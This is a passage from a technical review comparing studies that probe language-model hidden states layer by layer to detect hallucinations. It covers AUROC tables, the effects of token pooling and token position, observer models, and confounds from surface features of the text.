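| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.811 (85%) | 0.821 (88%) | 0.843 (93%) | 0.867 at layer 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 32 | 0.899 (92%) | 0.905 (94%) | 0.923 (98%) | 0.933 at layer 18 |

All three curves rise steadily from layer 2, flatten between layers 14 and 20, and then fall slightly. For Llama, layer 4 reaches 96% of the peak AUROC, very close to CH-Wang and colleagues' figure for a different task and an older model.

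The same probes look less impressive in F1. A detector that flags every step would score 0.56 for Llama, 0.53 for Qwen and 0.24 for DeepSeek, given how common hallucinated steps are in each model's chains. Layer 2 achieves 67% of the best layer's gain over this baseline for Llama, 82% for DeepSeek and only 30% for Qwen. The Qwen probe at layer 2 scores 0.579, barely better than flagging everything, although its AUROC is 0.811. The low F1 may come from the threshold, which Lu and colleagues fixed at 0.5 for the F1 scores they broke down by position in the chain. If they did the same here, tuning it for each layer might recover much of the difference.

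Layer 2's share of the peak layer's gain is also lower when measured against a stricter baseline. On Llama, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier without hidden states, using 32 statistics of the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, such as their mean, their minimum and the largest drop between neighbouring tokens. It reached an AUROC of 0.747. Measured from that score, layer 2's share is 60%.

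Part of the signal could come from a step's place in the chain. Errors are rarer in early steps, and concluding sentences tend to use different words from opening ones, so a probe could score above chance by recognising conclusions. Position can't explain the whole signal, though, because when Lu and colleagues split Llama's chains into thirds and scored each separately, the AUROC was about 0.89 in the first third and 0.82 in the last. They did not publish the same breakdown for layer 2, where position cues might account for more of the score.

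At layer 2 of a transformer, a token can draw only on what earlier tokens held after layer 1. The results of deeper computation can reach it only through the words the model went on to write. If the model writes "wait" or changes a number, for example, that text enters the next forward pass at layer 0, where every later layer can use it. Lu and colleagues attribute the strong early-layer scores to averaging over a sentence and suggest that later tokens inherit information that earlier tokens formed at deeper layers, but a transformer has no direct path for this. The layer-2 scores therefore show how much a shallow network can recover from the written chain.

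### Multiple-choice questions and model size

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and ARC-Challenge benchmarks and counted a wrong choice as a hallucination. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, using 1,000 questions and five-fold cross-validation. They tested both the base models and the instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow requests.

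| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Next-to-last layer | Last layer | First layer's share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B instruct | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.697 | 0.637 | 33% |
| 2B instruct | 0.601 | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.716 | 46% |
| 4B instruct | 0.690 | 0.838 | 0.827 | 0.798 | 56% |
| 9B instruct | 0.736 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.835 | 64% |
| 0.8B base | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.602 | 21% |
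| 2B base | 0.513 | 0.553 | 0.651 | 0.691 | 7% |
| 4B base | 0.653 | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.750 | 56% |
| 9B base | 0.726 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.844 | 66% |

The first layer's share nearly doubles between the smallest and the largest instruction-tuned model. From 0.8B to 9B, the first layer's score improves by 0.171 and the best layer's by 0.170, and the gap between them stays between 0.12 and 0.15 at all four sizes. The share rises because roughly the same gap is a smaller part of a larger total. This suggests that scores rise with scale across the whole curve, rather than that larger models do more of the processing in early layers.

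Chat prompts normally end in the same token, whose embedding alone would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any first-layer signal above that has to come from a single round of attention over the question, which is enough to pick up some of its words but not to work out the answer. The first layer may improve with model size because a larger model's mistakes are easier to predict from the topic. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, while MMLU extends to professional subjects. A 0.8B model may miss questions of both kinds almost at random, whereas a 9B model may fail mainly on the harder subjects.

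These shares are approximate. The table covers only four layers per model, and an unlisted layer may score higher, which would reduce the first layer's share. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.02, so the first-layer scores of the two smallest base models are indistinguishable from guessing.

*Detection Without Correction* covers a wider range of model sizes and finds a much less regular pattern. The study probed seven models on 500 trivia questions, again at the last prompt token. It also tried to correct wrong answers by steering, but this failed.

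| Model | Parameters | AUROC before the answer | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.619 | 9% |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.481 | 45% |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.631 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.663 | 47% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.658 | 59% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.603 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.630 | 85% |

The paper concludes that models below about 400 million parameters have no reliable signal. Its numbers don't support a clear threshold, because GPT-2 Small scores higher than Pythia-6.9B, a model almost 60 times as large. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, or about 66 of them, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than that error.

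The best layers are equally hard to interpret. Seven depths drawn at random between 0% and 100% could easily look like these, although the paper describes the optimal depth as varying systematically with scale and architecture. The peaks at 9% depth in GPT-2 Small and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B are therefore weak evidence about whether the signal appears early.

Pythia-410M's peak at the embeddings is doubtful. In a 12-layer model, 9% and 45% correspond to layers 1 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 11. That scale has 12 points, but a sweep over the embeddings and all 12 layers would have 13. The study may therefore have recorded the residual stream after each layer and numbered the first layer's output 0, in which case the best probe for Pythia-410M read activations that had already been through one layer of attention. Or it may have recorded the stream before each layer, which would make layer 0 the embeddings.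 But if every prompt ended in the same token, the probe would then have received the same vector every time and could not have scored above 0.5.

### Where the peak falls

Aiersilan's experiments with supplied answers show a more regular pattern. The three models ran with 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in four bits so that the model fits on a small graphics card. Each cell gives the linear probe's best layer and the AUROC at that layer.

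| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
| HaluEval (questions with a source text) | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia facts) | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |

Aiersilan reports peaks at layers 13 to 18 for Llama and Mistral and 19 to 25 for Qwen. The upper end of Qwen's range comes from a nonlinear probe on HaluEval, which scored 0.998 at layer 25, barely above the linear probe's 0.997 at layer 19. With linear probes alone, Qwen's range narrows to layers 19 to 20, a relative depth of about 0.7, compared with 0.41 to 0.56 for the other two models. A fourth dataset, of simple true and false statements, doesn't help locate the peak because AUROC stays near 1.0 over many late layers.

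Each test set contained only about 80 answers, so neighbouring layers can easily swap ranks. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model, around 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen, would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

A second measurement needs no trained probe. For each layer, Aiersilan divided the distance between the average truthful and average hallucinated hidden states by the spread within each class. If the averages are 3 units apart and the typical spread is 6, the ratio is 0.5. If in a later layer the averages are 9 units apart and the spread is also 9, the ratio is 1. In all three models, the ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off at about the depth where the probes did best, so the rise in the probes' scores is unlikely to be an artefact of their training.

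The peaks are at similar depths for answers that the models wrote themselves. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on closed-book questions, with GPT-4o judging the models' answers. On WebQuestions, a set of short questions about people, places and other entities, the best layer was about 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, 14 of 32 for LLaMA-2-7B and 28 of 35 for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's AUROC at its peak was 0.877. Gemma's peak is the least certain of the three because its curve fluctuated a lot from layer to layer.

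The DRIFT detector is a small transformer with between 4 and 30 million parameters. It receives the hidden states of many tokens and can compare them, so it could carry out computation that the language model has not yet done at that layer. The Qwen curve rises overall from layer 0 to its peak, even though this extra computation should help most at early layers. In a separate comparison at layer 19 on trivia questions, the small transformer beat the best simpler network, which read only the last token, by just 0.008 AUROC.

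In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) compared probes that read the last prompt token with probes that read a token near the end of the finished answer, using the same models for both. They tested them on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. The table gives the median best layer across the three datasets, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Before the answer | After the answer |
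|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 (0.68) | 19 (0.68) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 (0.69) | 25 (0.69) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 (0.83) | 57 (0.89) |

The best layer's relative depth changes with model size here, but its distance from the output hardly does. Before the answer, it is 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end in the three models, so Mrykhin and Malykh recommend counting from the last layer. This rule does not carry over to all model families, since Aiersilan's best layers for Llama are 15 to 19 layers from the end. The medians also include at least one arbitrary value, because the best linear probe for the 0.6B model on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.514 after the answer, which is close to chance.

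The method the paper is named after adds a few trainable vectors to the input, usually at the beginning, and trains them together with a linear probe while the language model stays frozen. Later tokens can attend to these vectors, which changes the hidden states the probe reads. On trivia questions with the 32B model, this raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. The best score in an ordinary sweep can therefore be well below what a probe could recover from the same frozen model. A layer that matched the ordinary probe's 0.755 would have a share of 100% in that sweep, but only 69% (0.255 / 0.368) of the improved probe's gain over chance.

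### What deeper layers add to earlier ones

A sweep measures each layer separately, so it can't show whether a strong score at layer 20 reflects anything that was missing from layers 1 to 19 combined. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) addressed this with a cumulative design, in which the probe can use every layer up to a cutoff.

They worked with individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron j has an activation z_j and a fixed output vector w_j, and the block adds the sum of all z_j w_j to the residual stream. In the models they used, a learned gate controls each activation. They ranked the neurons at the last prompt token by

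R_j = |mean of δ_j over hallucinated answers − mean of δ_j over truthful answers| × ‖w_j‖

where δ_j is the neuron's activation minus the value that entered its gate, and ‖w_j‖ is the length of its output vector. If δ_j averages 0.8 before hallucinated answers and 0.5 before truthful ones, and the output vector has length 2, the neuron's score is 0.6. The ranking came from 8,000 factual prompts per model. They then trained linear probes on the top-ranked neurons to predict errors on two other datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

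Probes limited to the lower layers performed poorly. Performance rose as neurons from the middle layers were added, then levelled off. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared cutoffs at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the layers on the two target datasets. The first 50% or 75% of layers gave the best result in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the full network was best in the other. This was despite most of the top-ranked neurons in the unrestricted ranking being in the upper layers. Those neurons apparently duplicate much of the information in the middle layers.

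The result does not depend on choosing the top-ranked neurons. On the prompts used for the ranking, a few thousand neurons picked at random did slightly better than the same number of top-ranked ones, with AUROCs of 0.829 against 0.825 for Mistral, 0.753 against 0.738 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.753 for Llama. The ranking helped most with very small sets. On trivia questions, 16 top-ranked neurons outperformed a linear probe on the last layer's entire hidden state.

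Derogar Odolou and colleagues also looked for the best single layer of the residual stream and found it at layer 25 of 32 in Mistral, 21 of 28 in Qwen and 31 of 32 in Llama. Using these layers instead of the last one made almost no difference on trivia questions. Nonlinear probes scored 0.826, 0.836 and 0.818 at these layers, and 0.826, 0.839 and 0.820 at the last layer.

Linear probes at the last layer did much worse, scoring 0.762, 0.720 and 0.749. On Aiersilan's supplied answers, by contrast, linear and nonlinear probes were almost equal. Before an answer exists, more of the signal may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some of the difference could also come from preprocessing, since Derogar Odolou and colleagues rescaled the inputs only for the nonlinear probes.

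### The sweeps compared

Scores in the table below are AUROCs unless marked F1, and brackets give the above-baseline share. "Plot only" means the paper shows the value in a figure without listing it.

| Study and model | Task | Answers | Tokens read | Early score | Best score | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | Summaries, dialogue, restaurants | Generated | Whole response, pooled | 95% of peak F1, from layer 4 at the earliest (67–88%) | F1 0.73–0.93 | 0.25–0.50; 1.0 for summaries |
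| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning steps | Generated | Whole sentence, pooled | 0.827 at layer 2 (86%) | 0.880 | 0.50 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning steps | Generated | Whole sentence, pooled | 0.811 at layer 2 (85%) | 0.867 | 0.71 |
| Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Reasoning steps | Generated | Whole sentence, pooled | 0.899 at layer 2 (92%) | 0.933 | 0.56 |
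| Yeom and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B instruct | Multiple choice | Generated | Last prompt token | 0.565 at first layer (33%) | 0.697 | Next to last of four layers listed |
| Yeom and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B instruct | Multiple choice | Generated | Last prompt token | 0.736 at first layer (64%) | 0.867 | Next to last of four layers listed |
| Aiersilan, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions and claims | Supplied | Last answer token | Plot only | 0.914–0.998 | 0.41–0.53 |
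| Aiersilan, Mistral-7B | Questions and claims | Supplied | Last answer token | Plot only | 0.904–0.998 | 0.44–0.56 |
| Aiersilan, Qwen2.5-7B | Questions and claims | Supplied | Last answer token | Plot only | 0.915–0.997 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | Factual questions | Generated | Question and answer | Plot only | 0.828 | 0.44 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions | Generated | Question and answer | Plot only | 0.877 | 0.71 |
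| Bhatnagar and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | Factual questions | Generated | Question and answer | Plot only | 0.831 | 0.80 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, Qwen3 0.6B, 8B, 32B | Trivia, mathematics, medicine | Generated | Last prompt token | Plot only | Plot only | 0.68, 0.69, 0.83 |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 | Factual prompts; scores from trivia | Generated | Last prompt token | Plot only | 0.826, 0.836, 0.818 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.97 |
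| *Detection Without Correction*, seven models | Trivia | Generated | Last prompt token | Plot only | 0.48–0.66 | 0–0.85 |

Once a probe can read the answer, the layer where the signal peaks depends more on the model than on the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, it peaks at layer 19 or 20 in Aiersilan's three datasets, at about layer 20 in DRIFT and at layer 20 in chain-of-thought reasoning. Lee and colleagues' plateau for the same model, at layers 17 to 21, also covers these layers. In Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the signal peaks between layers 13 and 17 in the first three of these studies. The tasks range from popular misconceptions to multi-step reasoning, and they include both supplied and generated answers. A sweep on one dataset is therefore a fair guide to where the signal will peak in the same model on another, but a relative depth of 0.5 found in Llama does not transfer well to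 Qwen.

Probes at the last prompt token tend to work best at deeper layers than probes that read the answer. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found the best layers to be 25 for Mistral and 31 for Llama, while Aiersilan found 13 to 18 for closely related versions. A model may need more layers to anticipate an error than to register one already in the text. But the two studies also used different questions, probes and labels. Mrykhin and Malykh changed only the probe's position, and the best layer before the answer was the same as after it in two models and slightly earlier in the third. Their comparison is better controlled, so the deeper peaks probably have some cause other than position.

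Early layers scored well in the two studies that pooled many tokens of text the model had already written. The early signal was weaker or absent where the probe used only the last prompt token, as in the smaller Qwen3.5 models and the lower layers in NeuroActiSep. Early layers may also score well when the model is given an answer instead of writing one. On HaluEval, for example, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention separated correct from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of up to 0.941.

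Two explanations fit this pattern equally well. The early signal may depend on the answer already being written, or on pooling across tokens, which means the model doesn't have to collect the information at one token. Lu and colleagues came close to separating these explanations when they also trained a probe on only the last token of each sentence. It scored 0.855 on Llama, compared with 0.878 for the weighted average, but they did not repeat the comparison across layers. If the last-token probe scored much lower than the weighted average at layer 2, pooling would account for much of the early signal in their data, while a gap of no more than two or three hundredths would make the written text the more likely source.

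## What can an early layer know at each token position?

In a transformer, the later layers can affect the earlier ones only through the text the model has already written. If this explains the early signal, a probe at layer 4 should detect hallucinations much better after the model has written an error than before. Pooling complicates the comparison because a probe can score well on an average over many tokens even when it does poorly on every single token.

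### How deep computation gets back to layer 0

Let h(ℓ, t) denote the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ. The model computes h(4, t) only from the layer-3 states of tokens 1 to t. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan et al., 2020) calls this a limitation of the design, because during generation the higher-layer states of earlier tokens have already been computed.

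Fan and colleagues built a transformer variant in which every layer can attend to a mixture of all layers' states at earlier tokens. In one test, models had to follow short programs that kept changing three variables. An ordinary four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, and doubling its depth to eight layers raised this only to 47.4%. The variant reached 99.1%. Each time a program changes a variable, an ordinary transformer can hold the new value only one layer above the old one, so it soon runs out of layers.

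A model that generates text has one way around the restriction. Its last layer, L, determines the probabilities for the next token, the model draws one, and the embedding of that token becomes the input at the next position:

h(L, t) → token t+1 → h(0, t+1) → … → h(4, t+1)

This path carries little information per token. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 15 bits, while a hidden state has thousands of entries. Those bits can still include the error itself.

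Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1978, and the model's summary begins "The bridge opened in 1978". The tokenizer splits "1978" into "19" and "78".

| Position | What layer 4 can draw on | Has the model written the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The article and the instruction | No |
| "19" | The same, plus "The bridge opened in 19" | No |
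| "78" | The same, plus the wrong ending of the year | Yes |
| Any later token | The same, plus whatever the model wrote next | Yes |

At "19", the last layer might give "32" a probability of 0.6 and "78" a probability of 0.35, and sampling might then pick "78". No hidden state at "19", even at the last layer, can reflect that outcome, because sampling happens afterwards.

At the next position, "78" enters at layer 0. Two layers are in principle enough to detect the mistake. In layer 1, attention can add the preceding words "opened in 19" to the reply's "78" and to the article's "32". In layer 2, attention from "78" can use that shared context to find "32", and the feed-forward block can compare the two numbers. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of attention heads that match contexts in a similar way in two-layer models. Llama-2 has enough layers to make this comparison by layer 4, though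 it may not do so.

Layer 4 receives the token that the deeper layers produced, but no information about why they produced it. If layers 15 to 25 mixed up the opening and the repairs, only the resulting "78" reaches layer 4. Every hidden state would be identical if a person had typed the same summary. This is why CH-Wang and colleagues could reconstruct the hidden states of a response by feeding the prompt and the finished text back through the model.

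They also point out that the signal may not be strongest at the wrong token. A network may compute it before making the mistake, or only later, while processing what it has written. The first possibility favours deep layers, which can encode that the model gives two years similar probabilities. An early layer would have to detect the risk of a mistake from the article and the words so far.

### Before the answer exists

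At the last prompt token, layer 4's activations depend only on the prompt. Yeom and colleagues' first-layer probes suggest that the prompt can be enough to produce some hallucination signal.

Deeper layers are also limited at this position. As Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, the last prompt token cannot reflect differences between answers sampled from the same prompt, because its hidden state is the same for all of them. Suppose a model answers half of its questions wrongly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Even if a probe at the last prompt token gave every question its exact risk, its AUROC on individual sampled answers would be only 0.80, while a probe that reads the answer could exceed that.

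In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) therefore trained probes to predict the risk. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and used the share of wrong ones as the training target, so a prompt with seven wrong answers had a target of 0.7. The usual target is 0 or 1, depending on whether the model's single most likely answer is right. On SQuAD, a set of questions about a supplied passage, the new targets raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.048 for all five models.

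### The token that holds the answer

Once the model has produced an answer, how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered, such as "Hartford" in a reply stating that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city. They trained linear probes on four models and ten datasets and chose the best layer separately for each position. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

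| Dataset | Last prompt token | Last generated token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Multi-step questions with source text | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average over all ten datasets | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model began its reply, and peaked at the exact answer. The last generated token can attend to the whole answer, yet the signal there was on average no stronger than at the last prompt token, so a token's ability to attend to the answer does not guarantee that the model moves the relevant information to it.

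What the model writes after the answer can also interfere with detection. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a Llama model was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It first answered "No" but concluded a few sentences later that the answer was yes. Detection improved when they cut each reply off after its first sentence and probed the last remaining token. The gain was larger for Llama, which often kept writing until it hit the length limit, than for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence.

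Orgad and colleagues' procedure could inflate the advantage of probing at the exact answer. For open-ended questions, they located correct answers by matching them to the reference, but used a language model to extract the answer from other replies. They excluded replies from which they could not extract a valid answer. The two methods may pick slightly different kinds of token, and a probe could use that difference to predict the label. The first-sentence rule avoids this problem because it needs no reference.

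The best layers in these experiments were mostly in the middle of the network or later, so the experiments do not show how well layer 4 does at "Hartford". But an early layer probably does best at an exact answer token, because the possibly wrong word is already in that token's own embedding.

### Why pooling can strengthen a shallow signal

A probe that averages over a response does not need to locate the error. It can also add up cues that are too weak to be useful at any one token.

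Let d be the difference between a probe's average scores for hallucinated and correct text, divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At d = 0.2, a single token gives an AUROC of 0.56, barely above guessing. Averaging 25 tokens with independent noise leaves the difference between the classes unchanged but divides the spread by √25 = 5. That raises d to 1 and AUROC to 0.76.

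Averaging has the opposite effect on a signal that is concentrated at one token.

| Signal in a 25-token response | AUROC at one token | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Weak at every token (d = 0.2) | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Strong at one token (d = 3), absent elsewhere | 0.98 at that token, 0.50 at the others | 0.66 |

Tokens in real text share much of their noise, so averaging them helps less. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of tokens, the average in the first row reaches only 0.65.

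A high pooled score at layer 4 therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the probe is adding up many faint cues, none of which identifies an error, or picking up a strong signal at the incorrect word. The strong signal could produce a high score especially if the probe learns how much weight to give each token, as CH-Wang and colleagues' pooling probes do.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, designed their training to find the single strongest token. Their labels cover whole names, dates and citations, which often include correct words. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. They combined two losses:

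(1 − ω) × (loss on every token) + ω × (loss on the highest-scoring token in each labelled span)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first, the probe learns from all tokens. By the end, it has to give a high score to only one token in a hallucinated span, but a low score to every token in a correct span.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested the effect of pooling on prompts. They compared CH-Wang and colleagues' pooling probe, which learns a weight for each token, with a baseline linear probe on the plain average of the prompt's hidden states. The table gives AUROCs on SQuAD.

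| Model | Plain average | Learned weights | Learned weights, risk as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.703 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.640 | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.780 |

The paper reports that the largest advantage of learned weights is 23.1 points (0.231 AUROC), but its tables show no gap of that size. On the three main datasets, the largest gap is 18.3 points with the same training labels and 21.5 points when the learned weights also have the risk as their target. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, the gap reaches 22.4 points.

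The learned weights did not always beat the plain average. On multi-step questions with Qwen2.5-3B, they scored 0.544 and the plain average scored 0.569. On multiple-choice questions with the same model, they scored exactly 0.500, which suggests that training failed. The baseline also used the last layer, which is often not the best one, so part of the gap may come from the choice of layer.

Still, the model generated none of these prompt tokens, so the gains cannot be explained by early layers reading the results of deeper computation that the model had written out. A better way of combining tokens can alone raise a score considerably. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained probes at five depths, from the first layer to the last, and found that intermediate layers often did best. They show the first layer's scores only in a plot.

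### A model that only reads

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared the last prompt token, a late response token and a pooled response in one experiment. The observer models received the source passages, the question and a finished response, and a linear probe read their hidden states.

The texts came from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked unsupported statements in responses by six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama-2. The models answered questions, wrote summaries and turned structured data into text. Rathmayr and colleagues used 5,000 training responses to compare positions and layers. The table gives cross-validated AUROCs, with each single-token probe at its best layer.

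| What the probe reads | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Second-last response token | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Average over the response, best layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over the response, last layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |

These results partly support both explanations for the strong early scores in the previous experiments. Moving from the last prompt token to a single token near the end of the response raised the score by 0.11 to 0.18. Averaging over the response raised it by another 0.10 to 0.12. The average scored higher than the single response token at every layer tested, by at least 0.07.

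This conflicts with earlier studies, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which averaging across tokens did worse than using the last token because early tokens cannot attend to later ones. The task may explain the difference. RAGTruth responses can contain an unsupported statement anywhere, and the last tokens may hold little information about a mistake several sentences earlier.

The score of 0.52 at the last prompt token is oddly low. This is partly because RAGTruth pairs each source with responses from all six models. The observer's state before the response is the same for all six, although the models' hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%. But the rates also differ between tasks, from 18% to 64%, and the task is obvious from the prompt. A detector that recognised only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test set. Perhaps the 5,000 training responses contained a different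 mix of tasks.

However, task recognition cannot explain the final results. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their final probes on all 15,090 training responses, after compressing each averaged hidden state to 512 numbers to limit overfitting. These probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. They still scored between 0.770 and 0.880 within a single task, where recognising the task doesn't help.

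The experiment did not test early layers, so it does not show how early the signal starts. The sweep covered seven layers in the upper half of each observer, and the best layer was always near the middle of the network. For Llama, it was the lowest layer tested, so a lower one might have done better.

### What an observer's success implies

An observer model has only the response, its source and whatever its own weights store. It can't access the writer model's hidden states, such as those from when the writer gave similar probabilities to 1932 and 1978. If a probe on the observer detects hallucinations, then the response and its source contain a usable signal, and a model other than the writer can make it linearly readable.

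Rathmayr and colleagues present this kind of probing as new, but CH-Wang and colleagues had already done it with the 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2. The introduction to that paper suggests that the writing model's hidden states contain features that a separate classifier could not easily get from the text. The equally good results with the two observer models give little support to that idea, although all three models belong to the same family and may process text in similar ways.

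Rathmayr and colleagues ran a broader test on RAGTruth, which contains responses written by six models. They retrained their probes with one model's responses left out, and performance on those responses changed by no more than about 0.02 on average. The probes therefore don't depend much on having been trained on a particular model's responses. The study did not train a comparable probe on a writing model's own hidden states, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer's instead.

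For closed-book answers, the observer also has to supply the facts. Obeso and colleagues still found that probes on one model could reliably detect invented names, dates and citations in other models' writing. They placed their probes at 95% of the network's depth, so the observer could use almost all of its layers to retrieve those facts.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) provide some evidence from lower layers. They tested seven observer models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on RAGTruth and obtained AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.837. Their detector mostly used summary statistics instead of full hidden states, and the most important statistic was how strongly each head attended to the source. Some of the statistics came from seven consecutive layers chosen by cross-validation.

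| Observer | Layers | Chosen window |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 6–12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 8–14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 5–11 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 28 | 7–13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 2–8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 7–13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 9–15 |

All seven windows start in the lower third of the network or at its edge, and the window for Qwen2.5-7B ends less than a third of the way through the model. Rathmayr and colleagues tested no layer that low in the same model. Besides the window, the detector received statistics from every other layer and the score of a separate hallucination detector, so its AUROC does not measure what the window could achieve alone. Still, the windows suggest that attention to the source already differs between faithful and hallucinated text in the lower layers, before the depth at which linear probes usually peak.

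## Are early-layer probes reading surface features of the text?

If every correct answer in a dataset is a short phrase and every wrong one is a full sentence, a probe can separate them at layer 0 by detecting the final full stop, without using any information about truth. Real datasets rarely differ this sharply, but several properties of a text are readable within a layer or two and could correlate with the label.

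| Surface feature | Where a linear probe can read it | Why it might accompany hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Layer 0, at the word itself | Errors may cluster in names and numbers |
| Writing style | Layer 0, if the probe pools the answer | A different author may have written the wrong answers |
| Question type | Layer 0 if the probe pools the prompt, otherwise layer 1 | Some topics are harder than others |
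| Length | Layer 1 | A longer answer has more places to go wrong |
| Overlap with the source | Layer 1 | Unsupported claims often use words the source lacks |

Text length is the least obvious of these surface features. If an attention head scores all tokens equally, each gets a weight of 1/n in a text of n tokens. The first token's weight is then 0.02 in a 50-token text and 0.005 in a 200-token text, and a probe can read that difference from the residual stream.

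A linear probe can reach a fairly high AUROC by combining surface features that each correlate only weakly with hallucination. Suppose hallucinated answers average 23 words and correct ones 20, with a standard deviation of 5 words in each class. The gap is 0.6 standard deviations, so length alone would give an AUROC of Φ(0.6 / √2), or 0.66. A linear probe that combines four independent features of that strength would have a gap of 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.80. That is close to the 0.811 that Lu and colleagues found at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B.

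If early-layer probes rely on surface features of the text, simple measurements of those features should predict hallucination nearly as well as the probes do. The probes should also fail on data where those features don't predict the label.

### Attention to words that match the source

One early measurement needs no trained probe at all. Aiersilan recorded how widely the last answer token spreads its attention, using the entropy

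H = −Σ α_j ln α_j

averaged over the heads of a layer. H is zero when all the attention falls on one token and highest when every token gets an equal share. On HaluEval's questions, which come with a source passage, the first layer's entropy separated correct from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.941 in Llama, 0.902 in Mistral and 0.866 in Qwen. The result did not carry over to the three datasets without a passage. There, the best of the first, middle and last layers scored between 0.489 and 0.774, and the best layer was never the first.

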